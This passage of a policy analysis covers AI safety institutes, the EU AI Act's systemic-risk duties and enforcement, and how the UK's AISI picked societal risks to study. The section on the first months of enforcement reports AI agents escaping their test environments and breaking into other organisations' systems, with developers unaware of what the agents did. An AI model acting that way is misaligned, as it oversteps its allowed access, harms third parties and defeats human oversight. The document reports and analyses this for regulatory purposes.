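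US CAISI would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also investigate foreign influence through the AI systems of America's adversaries. Because foreign influence affects public opinion, the new remit still covered one effect on society, but only when a foreign government was responsible.

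In December 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name, as its two largest members had already done. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, agreed at a meeting in San Diego, and announced that the UK would coordinate the Network. The US remained a member. When the Network published a list of agreed practices in early 2026, NIST announced it in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

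AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists eight points on which ten governments agree, including that an evaluation needs a clear objective, that others should be able to repeat it, and that it should take account of different languages and cultures. Few evaluators would dispute these points. Members and companies had not settled two questions that research on systemic risk needs answered. One is whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing being measured could lead to harm in the real world. The other is how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and its setting, instead of the model alone.

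The Network met again in July 2026, in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference. It had just finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for organisations that test models independently of the developer. The document covers choosing a benchmark, getting the best performance out of a model, running the test and finding errors in it. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, and studies of whether AI makes people better at a task. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although shared interpretation had been one of the four priorities in 2024. Interpretation includes judging whether an error rate that is acceptable in an office is too high for an ambulance control room.

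Three institutes published their own papers for the Seoul meeting. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's paper covered testing whole systems in realistic settings, Canada's covered what evaluators should publish or withhold, and France's covered what to test first when money and time are short. The Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

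The Network's members share methods, translations, test data, software and an agenda for improving evaluation. They share much less about companies' unreleased models, and CSIS pointed out early on that the law may prevent some institutes from sharing sensitive information. The Network has no joint programme for finding out where AI is in use or what depends on it.

### Eight national programmes

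The institutes also sit within different organisations, which affects what they can study. CSIS found in late 2024 that most of the established institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year and 20 to 30 staff, mainly technical. The UK was the exception, with about £50 million a year. The table compares eight countries, of which India and China are outside the Network. A dash means there is no reliable separate figure.

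| Country | Host of the institute | Published money | Main public research on effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $47.7 million extra requested for 2025, including other AI work | Department of Labor and the federal statistical agencies |
| Canada | The federal industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | Statistics Canada, and universities funded through the research organisation CIFAR |
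| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, on work and firms |
| South Korea | ETRI, a government-funded research institute | $1.8 million a year for synthetic content | The institute, on synthetic content; the Korea Development Institute, on jobs |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | – | Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, on false content |
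| Australia | The federal industry department | A$29.9 million to set it up | CSIRO, the national science agency; Jobs and Skills Australia |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | About $2.4 million for the mission's safety strand | Universities working with the mission |
| China | No single host; an association of universities and state institutes | – | The association's member institutes |

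In nearly every row, the last column names a body other than the safety institute. South Korea and Australia are partial exceptions. South Korea's institute has its own funding for work on synthetic content. Australia can draw on CSIRO for both kinds of work, since researchers from CSIRO's Data61 division also contributed expertise to the second joint exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

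An institute can benefit from being housed in a research organisation. ETRI, for example, helped to organise the Korean institute's international conference in July 2026. Luma's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security (SFASS)* lists the science ministry as the host and Microsoft and Google as partners. But a research organisation, like a university, has no power to demand data from firms.

India and China chose looser structures. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub with universities and other partners as spokes, and the IndiaAI Mission has funded work on bias, deepfakes and algorithm auditing. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February, bringing together existing bodies that include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but its members still run their own research, which makes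 it hard to tell how much China spends on AI safety or who decides what to study.

The United States has the most developed research outside its institute. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the Department of Labor to set up a research hub on AI and the workforce, and asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study the labour market using data they already collect. The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. This is better evidence than most countries have, but the survey was designed to track adoption, so it cannot show whether many firms depend on the same model.

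In November 2024 the US institute launched a taskforce with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health to test models for dangers to national security and public safety, including dangers to critical infrastructure. The US therefore divided two large parts of systemic risk, infrastructure and employment, between agencies with different data, and approached infrastructure as a security problem.

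### Should an institute keep to security?

The renamings started an argument about what such an institute is for. Some argue that it should keep to dangers it can measure, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its staff know how to test models but have no special skill in surveying workers or voters. It also depends on companies' cooperation for access, unless the law compels them to provide it. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, told CSIS that all the leading developers had agreed to let it test their models. Developers might be less willing if the tests led to reports on unemployment or political bias.

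A narrow remit is also easier to defend when governments change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties (Chris MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). On that reading, dropping "safety" from the name was acceptable if it kept the laboratory open.

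Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, read the same event as a shift in priorities away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competition. The practical worry is that no agency is then responsible for dealing with widespread harm. A labour department looks at jobs and a bank regulator looks at banks, but the common cause may be one model that neither can test.

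A rule that covers only "demonstrable" risks will also tend to leave out those that take a long time to demonstrate. Researchers can show in a laboratory that a model helps someone write malicious software, but showing that a profession is losing its skills takes years and many workplaces. The Network warns evaluators about a smaller version of this problem in its guidance, because deciding to mark a test automatically can draw them towards whatever is easy to score by machine.

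Those who favour the narrow remit can reply that other parts of government are better placed to study society than an institute of thirty engineers, because statistical offices have the surveys and regulators have the legal powers. CSIS similarly advised the Network to carry out a few specific projects well before attempting everything.

This reply is right about who should run the surveys, but it assumes that someone has given the rest of the work to those other bodies, and in the US this happened only in part. Research on jobs got a hub within two months of the renaming, but the same Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI risk framework. Even when another agency does the social research, it needs the institute's help to know what the models can do and which products contain them. A security remit seems defensible if a named body is responsible for the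 other subjects and the institute has a duty to assist it. Otherwise, the critics have the stronger argument.

The dividing line is also less clear than either side suggests. An attack on an AI supplier that serves half the country's clinics is a cybersecurity matter, but the damage depends almost entirely on how many of those clinics can operate without the supplier.

### Agreements between two countries

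Before the Network existed, institutes cooperated in pairs. The US and the UK signed a memorandum in April 2024, the US opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office on evaluation tools, and the UK made arrangements with Canada and France. The UK has since reached agreements with Australia and Germany.

Two governments can agree to things that ten would not, such as exchanging staff, choosing a subject that matters to both, and sharing classified or commercially sensitive findings if they already trust each other with such material. Germany signed the Seoul statement but has no seat of its own in the Network, so an agreement with the UK is also a more direct route to AISI than going through the European Commission.

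Bilateral agreements scale badly, though, because ten members would need 45 of them to connect everyone, and results from one pair's method may not be comparable with another's. CSIS argued for the Network in 2024 on the grounds that bilateral work limits the scope of research and that a larger group can avoid duplicating it. Most questions about systemic risk require comparisons between countries. If Britain and Australia both found that their hospitals rely heavily on one supplier, they would need data from more countries to tell whether this is normal.

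Bilateral agreements also favour countries with something to offer, such as a large institute, a leading developer or computing power.

### Countries with little say in the tests

CSIS wanted the Network to stay open to new members but suggested that they first show a minimum of expertise, since a bigger group would move more slowly. But some countries join such efforts partly to gain expertise. Kenya's experience as the only African member shows both the benefits and the limits of membership.

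In the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. France's was the only other institute outside the two leaders to contribute new tasks. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and supplied the annotation guides. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained influence over the content of the tests while others kept control of the framework and infrastructure. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automatic judges were least reliable, and the people best able to notice this had little control over the judges.

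Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African teams often designed the study but ran it on free credits from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These credits expire and may not be renewed. Only two projects had a high degree of independence: Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, a South African study of sentiment in five languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The more informative result is that no project achieved a high degree of independence just by designing its own study.

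One argument for local research is that outsiders can miss local conditions. Qhala, a Kenyan group, criticised OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. A model could do well on HealthBench and still be a poor choice for a clinic in Kisumu. The argument also applies to research on dependence on AI, since a survey of British hospitals is little help in judging what a clinic in Malawi could fall back on during an outage.

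One objection is that dividing the labour is efficient and avoids building ten copies of the same platform. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. The published reports don't show whether either institute wanted to do more. Adan and colleagues accept this. Their fairly modest proposals are that each participant should lead at least one part of an exercise, have direct access to the models, and be free to keep using the tools it helped to build.

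Some AI research can be done with little money. SAfriSenti had no specific funding and ran on university computers and paid cloud services, and a Spanish team used a single consumer graphics card to test its ultrasound model on scans from five African countries. Kenya's institute already has permanent staff and a mandate of several years, but there is no public record of it having its own computing power. Giving it direct access for the next exercise would cost little and show whether it chooses different risks when it can run the tests itself.

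## 2024 to 2026: systemic risk as a legal duty in the European Union

The European Union's AI Office tests models with the rest of the Network and also enforces the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act requires the companies behind the most advanced models to study the systemic risks of those models at their own expense and report the results to the European Commission, which runs the AI Office. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Act defines systemic risk narrowly, covering only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

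### How the law picks out a model

The Act identifies those models by the amount of computation used to train them. Article 51, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take over 300 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips about twelve days.

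The provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the provider can then argue that the model's characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, using criteria that include the number of users. The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that its guidelines on these rules are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

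Training computation is a convenient test because a company can calculate it before release, when nobody knows how people will use the model, but the test goes out of date. Independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and wrote it for about five to fifteen providers. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the chapter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. Their suggestions included raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, and giving providers a faster way to contest the presumption.

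The threshold does not measure how many people depend on a model. The Commission could try to classify a widely used older model by its impact, but it would have to reconcile that decision with the Act's definition of systemic risk.

### What providers must do

Article 55 gives the providers of these models further duties. They must evaluate each model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including the sources of those risks, whether in the model's development, release or use. They must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must also protect the model against theft and attack.

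The Act covers all this in a few lines, which the Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 turns into a procedure. Signing is voluntary, and the full text, republished in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), states that a signature is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed by July 2026. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

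Under the safety chapter, a provider first writes a general framework for managing risk, including the levels of risk it considers acceptable. For each model, it then lists possible systemic risks, describes how each could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report documenting these steps, and it must keep the report up to date.

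According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, describes how they compile a list from broader types of risk, namely those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. The examples range from threats to critical sectors to harm to democratic processes.

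Apart from manipulation, most effects on society therefore fall into the open-ended part of the exercise, where the provider first decides whether a risk exists. Suppose a provider learns that half of Europe's hospitals use its model. It has a reason to list an outage as a systemic risk, since the preamble to the chapter calls for signatories to consider current adoption rates and where they are heading. But it could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, because an outage would disrupt the hospitals just as much if they all relied on a weaker model. The AI Office can challenge that reasoning.

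The chapter also applies to models, not to the finished systems that hospitals buy, although providers should consider the software likely to surround a model.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also cut a company off from the EU market and interview its staff, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

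A regulation of 20 July 2026, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out the Commission's powers when it evaluates a model. The Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run it. Its testers can inspect and change the system's internal state during an exchange, and their access can match or exceed that of the provider's employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off the logs that would show what the testers were doing. Those logs could reveal the test questions, and the provider could then prepare its next model for them.

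The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and must consider any contracts they had with a provider in at least the previous twelve months. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has provisionally found that the provider broke the law.

The Network does not give its members this kind of access, and its first two joint exercises used models that anyone could download. But evaluations on this scale need many skilled people.

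### Staff, scientists and the panel's alerts

When the Code appeared in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter praised the AI Office's technical staff but thought there were far too few of them. They wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole, and cited AISI, which has no law to enforce, as the model for recruiting them. They also complained that nobody at the Office was responsible for following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the Office.

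The Commission has since done part of this. McNeil reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies as enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose subjects include model testing, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. In November 2026 the Office briefed an advisory body on recent capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so someone there now tracks frontier AI.

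The Act also created a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a particular model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should be classified as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate. An alert could be useful where a provider has left a risk off its list, because the panel does not depend on the provider's view of which risks count.

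*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained its full powers. But the Commission announced the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. In October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor new models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's description of the panel mentions no alerts so far, though the Commission may simply not have published any.

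Most of the panel's members are academics, and their expertise includes "emergent systemic risks". But an alert has to concern a specific model. If the panel suspected that Europe's power companies relied too heavily on AI in general, it could advise the AI Office to look into the question but could not issue an alert.

Research of that kind suits the EU's other scientific bodies better. The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service, and Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, supports universities and companies through open calls. Both can choose subjects outside the Act's definition. As in the UK, however, a research grant does not give its recipient the power to demand data, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office may share.

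### Harmful manipulation, from the provider to the AI Office

Harmful manipulation means, roughly, using a model to distort what many people believe or do, through deception or targeted persuasion. Of the risks that providers must assess, it most directly concerns society. The table shows step by step how the Code applies to it, using a political campaign as the example.

| Stage | What the provider does | What the AI Office receives |
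|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Describes how harm could come about, such as personalised false messages to voters | The scenario |
| Analysis | Reviews outside evidence, tests the model and estimates the risk | Methods, results and estimate |
| Decision | Compares the estimate with its own limits | The limits and the reasons for them |
| Safeguards | Trains the model to refuse, or bans suspicious accounts | A description of the measures |
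| After release | Monitors use and keeps track of incidents | Updated reports, and reports of serious incidents |

The reports give the AI Office every signatory's assessment of the same risk before release, which an institute working by agreement might never see. Because each provider sets its own limits, comparing these assessments may be the most valuable use of the reports. If one company accepts a level of persuasiveness that another considers too dangerous, the Office can ask both to explain why.

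The reports are much less informative about the harm itself. A trial can measure how far a conversation with a model shifts people's opinions, but the effect on an election also depends on how many voters the campaign reaches, what else they read and what the other side does. The provider sees what its customers type into its model but usually can't see where the model's output goes.

A campaign can also escape notice by using several models. Suppose a political group sends 60,000 messages a day and spreads the work evenly over five companies' models. If each provider investigates when it detects 20,000 related messages, none of them will notice the campaign, because each sees only 12,000. The AI Office would receive an accurate report from each provider, but none of the reports would mention the campaign. If one of the models is free to download and the group runs it on its own computers,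 that model's provider sees none of the group's messages.

Incident reports are also poorly suited to this risk. According to the law firm BCLP, providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Unlike those events, a slow change in what people believe has no particular date, and a provider could reasonably fail to notice when it became serious.

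Other authorities hold some of the missing evidence. The Act bans certain manipulative systems and requires labels on deepfakes. The AI Office enforces these rules for systems from the same provider as the underlying model and for those built into the largest platforms and search engines, while national authorities enforce them for most other systems. A national regulator might therefore hold evidence about a chatbot that spreads false claims while the AI Office holds the test results for the model inside it, and someone would have to combine the two.

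### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he probably saw the letters. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

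Much of what followed concerned incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, urged providers to bring their models under control and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

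In early November the Commission put further questions to both companies. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the answers on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December it had not penalised either company.

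The case may depend on whether the Act applies to tests at all. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers models still being tested. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents might show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

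Article 55 gives this theory some support, because it expressly includes risks that arise from a model's development. But the exemption must still have some effect, and only the Court of Justice can settle how far it extends. The answer affects research as well as penalties, because if testing is exempt, the AI Office may have no right to information about the period when a provider learns most about a new model.

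The publicly described requests have concerned security, monitoring, incidents and training data. None of the accounts mentions manipulation or dependence on a model, although Mätzler reports extra questions on Article 55 that could cover them. A new enforcer would naturally start with break-ins that were in the news.

### Compelled evidence, one model at a time

The power to compel disclosure gives the AI Office a clear advantage over a body that relies on agreement, which can only ask again when companies provide too little. According to press reports cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests.

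A company can't report what it does not know, even under a legal duty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), one reason she gave was that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

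In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about computation and test results. The evaluation powers would allow much of this checking, so the EU mainly lacks the staff and expertise to do it.

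A deeper problem is that the scheme assesses models one at a time. A report on the tool that the ten firms share does not have to include the fact that they share it. Risks from interactions between models are even harder to capture. If agents built on three companies' models together caused a fall in share prices, all three Model Reports could be accurate without describing the risk. This gap is a practical consequence of what Hacker and colleagues call the Act's conceptual error.

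Defenders of the approach reply that the narrow focus is deliberate. The experts who drafted the safety chapter described the Code as one part of a wider regulatory regime, and urged the Commission to state plainly that these duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Other laws can deal with other harms. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot Grok under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology suppliers, which supervisors can use to see where the whole sector depends on one company.

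This is a good reply for biological weapons or loss of control, because those dangers grow with a model's capabilities and a small office would achieve little by trying to oversee every chatbot in Europe. It is weaker for dependence, because the financial registers cover only finance, and a hospital and a power company that rely on the same model answer to different authorities.

The AI Office could fill part of this gap without a new law. It could ask each of the five to fifteen providers in scope which sectors its largest customers belong to, then combine the answers into a rough map of dependence. A survey of the customers would need thousands of replies. The map would be incomplete, because many organisations buy AI through a reseller and may not appear in the provider's records. A provider might also object that the Commission can demand only the information it needs to check compliance,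 as Mondaq describes the power. But the duty to assess systemic risks at Union level includes risks from a model's use, which a provider can hardly assess without knowing roughly who uses the model.

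## Mid-2025: how the UK institute chose which societal risks to study

No law like the EU's AI Act specified which risks the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) should study. In 2024 it left much of the choice to the researchers who applied for its systemic safety grants, and the resulting projects covered subjects as different as telecoms networks and smart wearables. In 2025 it began to set priorities for its own staff.

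The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, covers six areas of risk. Five are cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, other crime, AI systems that act without human control, and AI that manipulates people. The sixth, Societal Resilience, was new that year and covered what happens when frontier AI spreads widely and interacts with the economy and society. AISI prioritised risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI especially worsens, and that a government research body is best placed to reduce.

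Under Societal Resilience, AISI planned to model how six large risks were developing: over-reliance on AI, instability in markets or communications when many AI agents interact, harm to health or security from unreliable outputs, economic instability from labour market changes, AI built into critical infrastructure, and the mass spread of AI-generated content. It planned to focus on the sectors that matter most in people's lives, especially where people encounter AI in ways they "cannot necessarily control or consent to".

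### The team and its rule

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced its Societal Resilience team on 24 July in *Navigating the uncharted*. The team was to monitor where and how people were using frontier AI and give the government evidence-based assessments of the risks. Its methods came partly from technical AI research, such as working out how a model could lead to harm and testing the most it can do, and partly from the social sciences, such as experiments on how people use AI. The team also planned to collect data automatically from public websites, which mattered because it could not compel anyone to hand over data.

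The team chose risks that met three conditions: current or near-term frontier AI enabled the risk, the risk could cause serious harm, and the team believed it could "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against" that harm. AISI did not say how many years "near-term" covers or how much harm counts as serious. The third condition requires that the team can both track and reduce the harm, so a harm that researchers can measure but nobody can reduce would fail it.

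The rule produced four priorities:

- critical over-reliance, where operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecoms networks come to depend on AI for important decisions
- emotional dependence on human-like systems such as AI companions, particularly among young and vulnerable people
- fraud and other crime
- instability in the financial system as AI agents make more interconnected decisions

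AISI did not show how it had scored each candidate, but comparing the four chosen risks with the May list suggests that existing methods influenced the choice. Emotional dependence and fraud were not among the large risks that AISI had planned to model under Societal Resilience. They came from its work on human influence and criminal misuse, where it already had laboratory studies of people's attachment to chatbots and tests of whether models help criminals. The labour market had been among those large risks, but in July AISI listed it with broader subjects it was "interested in monitoring", along with the information ecosystem and the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice.

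AISI also dropped consent from its stated criteria. People usually choose to talk to an AI companion, while a patient or defendant may have no say in whether a hospital or court uses AI. If AISI had kept consent as a criterion, the case for prioritising healthcare and justice would have been stronger. Over-reliance on AI in the power supply would have qualified either way, because few people can opt out of the grid.

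AISI planned four kinds of work on these subjects. The team would first map which operators use AI and for which tasks, including unapproved use by staff. It would then measure vulnerability, meaning which operators could manage without the AI and whether one operator's failure would spread to others. For monitoring, it would repeat some of these measurements as models and habits change. Finally, it would test remedies, such as a technical safeguard or a rule that operators must practise working by hand.

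Mapping could reveal that ten firms share one tool. But firms seldom say on their websites which model their software contains, so data from public sources would probably miss much of the sharing.

### Commissioning outside work

AISI also used its Challenge Fund, which had opened in March 2025, to pay other researchers to study its four priorities. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists societal resilience as one of the fund's four areas, alongside safeguards, control and alignment, which are mainly about models. If AISI had divided the fund's £5 million equally, societal resilience would have received £1.25 million, enough for six grants of the maximum size. The first round of systemic safety grants had offered up to £4 million.

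Universities and non-profits in any country could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000, according to the fund's page from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A company such as Newton's Tree, which had won a systemic safety grant, would apparently not have qualified. Shortlisted applicants worked with a research sponsor at AISI to improve their proposals before the final decision. This gave AISI more influence over methods than it had under the earlier scheme, and so a better chance of getting results it could combine. It probably also made AISI less likely to receive ideas its own staff would not have thought of.

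The time limits for each stage add up to 34 weeks between a first application and the start of a project, which is slow when the models being studied can go out of date in that time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first planned to pay Challenge Fund recipients only after approving their final report. After complaints, it switched to monthly payments in arrears, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. This made the scheme more practical for small charities, which can rarely pay researchers for a year before receiving any money. By then, three months after the fund's launch, AISI had received more than a hundred applications and revised the fund's priorities to match its research agenda. In 2026, Granted AI, a grant directory, listed the fund as closed to applications.

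### Fraud and gradual disempowerment under the same rule

AI-enabled fraud easily meets all three conditions. Criminals already use AI to write and voice more convincing scams, and victims can lose their savings. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published three weeks before the team's introduction, describes several ways to track the problem. AISI staff work with government crime experts to find the stages of a crime where AI would help criminals most. They also test models, search anonymised public records of AI use for signs of misuse, and ask specialists to act as criminals.

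One test from the May agenda shows why this work is feasible. AISI and other government bodies wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting its internal controls. They reworded the requests to make a large set and gave them to several models, and another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. If a model often gives substantial help, its developer knows the training to refuse such requests is too weak, and can improve it and repeat the test to check whether the change worked.

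AISI acknowledged that these tests used only single text requests and measured only whether a model would comply. The tests also can't show how many people lose money. Police forces and banks hold that evidence, but AISI can at least ask for it, because a fraud has a victim, a date and a sum of money. The Alan Turing Institute urged AISI to make fraud an immediate priority in its misuse testing, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce*.

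Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, would probably fare much worse, though AISI did not publish a verdict on it. The possible harm is far greater than that of fraud, but it is debatable whether current or near-term AI enables it. Organisations can already hand over some decisions to AI, but the full process would need more capable systems and probably many years.

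It fails on feasibility. If wages fell as a share of national output, AI could be the cause, but so could trade, taxation or weaker trade unions. There is also no obvious remedy to test. A developer can't train a model to refuse ordinary office work the way it can train one to refuse to help an embezzler, and each decision to delegate a task may be sensible for the person who makes it.

A feasibility condition can therefore exclude a risk however large it is. Suppose one study is certain to prevent 5% of £100 million in fraud, saving £5 million. Another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing 5% of a £100 billion harm, which is also worth £5 million on average. The condition selects the fraud study, and would still do so if the other study had a one-in-a-hundred chance and was therefore worth ten times as much.

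The best defence of the rule is that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion. A team that multiplied huge harms by guessed probabilities could justify studying almost anything, and would have little to show the ministers who fund it. This is a good reason for a small new team to start with fraud, but a weaker one for never studying disempowerment, because feasibility depends partly on earlier research. For example, AISI could test whether models would help embezzlers only after somebody had written the requests.

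A sensible compromise would be to spend a small part of the budget on making neglected risks measurable. For example, researchers could record how often officials in a benefits office overrule an AI's recommendations, and whether they do so less often each year. AISI's work on over-reliance could include such a study, so part of the disempowerment problem might satisfy the rule if researchers defined it narrowly enough.

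### Two other ways to choose

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a way of thinking about such risks that starts from what society can do about them. It compares the problem with climate change, where governments try to reduce emissions but also build flood defences. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on AI itself act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the last three, by avoiding dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects.

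The table applies this to two of their examples. One is an email scam in which a criminal targets a company's staff to steal its secrets. The other is the loss of control to AI decision-makers, which closely resembles gradual disempowerment.

| | Targeted email scam | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A criminal uses AI to write deceptive messages to staff | Institutions rely on AI for more decisions because it seems more efficient |
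| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the company's files | AI makes important decisions on a large scale without effective oversight |
| Wider effects | A hostile state buys a weapon's design | Harmful decisions and possibly a lasting loss of human control |
| Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find | Limit automation in some roles until the systems prove trustworthy |
| Defence | Train staff and restrict access to secret files | Require human approval and audits, and protect whistleblowers |
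| Remedy | Plant misleading documents among the real ones | Remove harmful AI decision-makers and share reports of incidents |

Both columns are full, although only the scam would be easy to track. Bernardi and colleagues do not say which threat is more likely or more important, so a funder would need a rule for choosing between them. Given their argument, the natural rule is to favour risks that controls on AI will do little to stop. They expect such controls to weaken as training becomes cheaper and more people can build capable models. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

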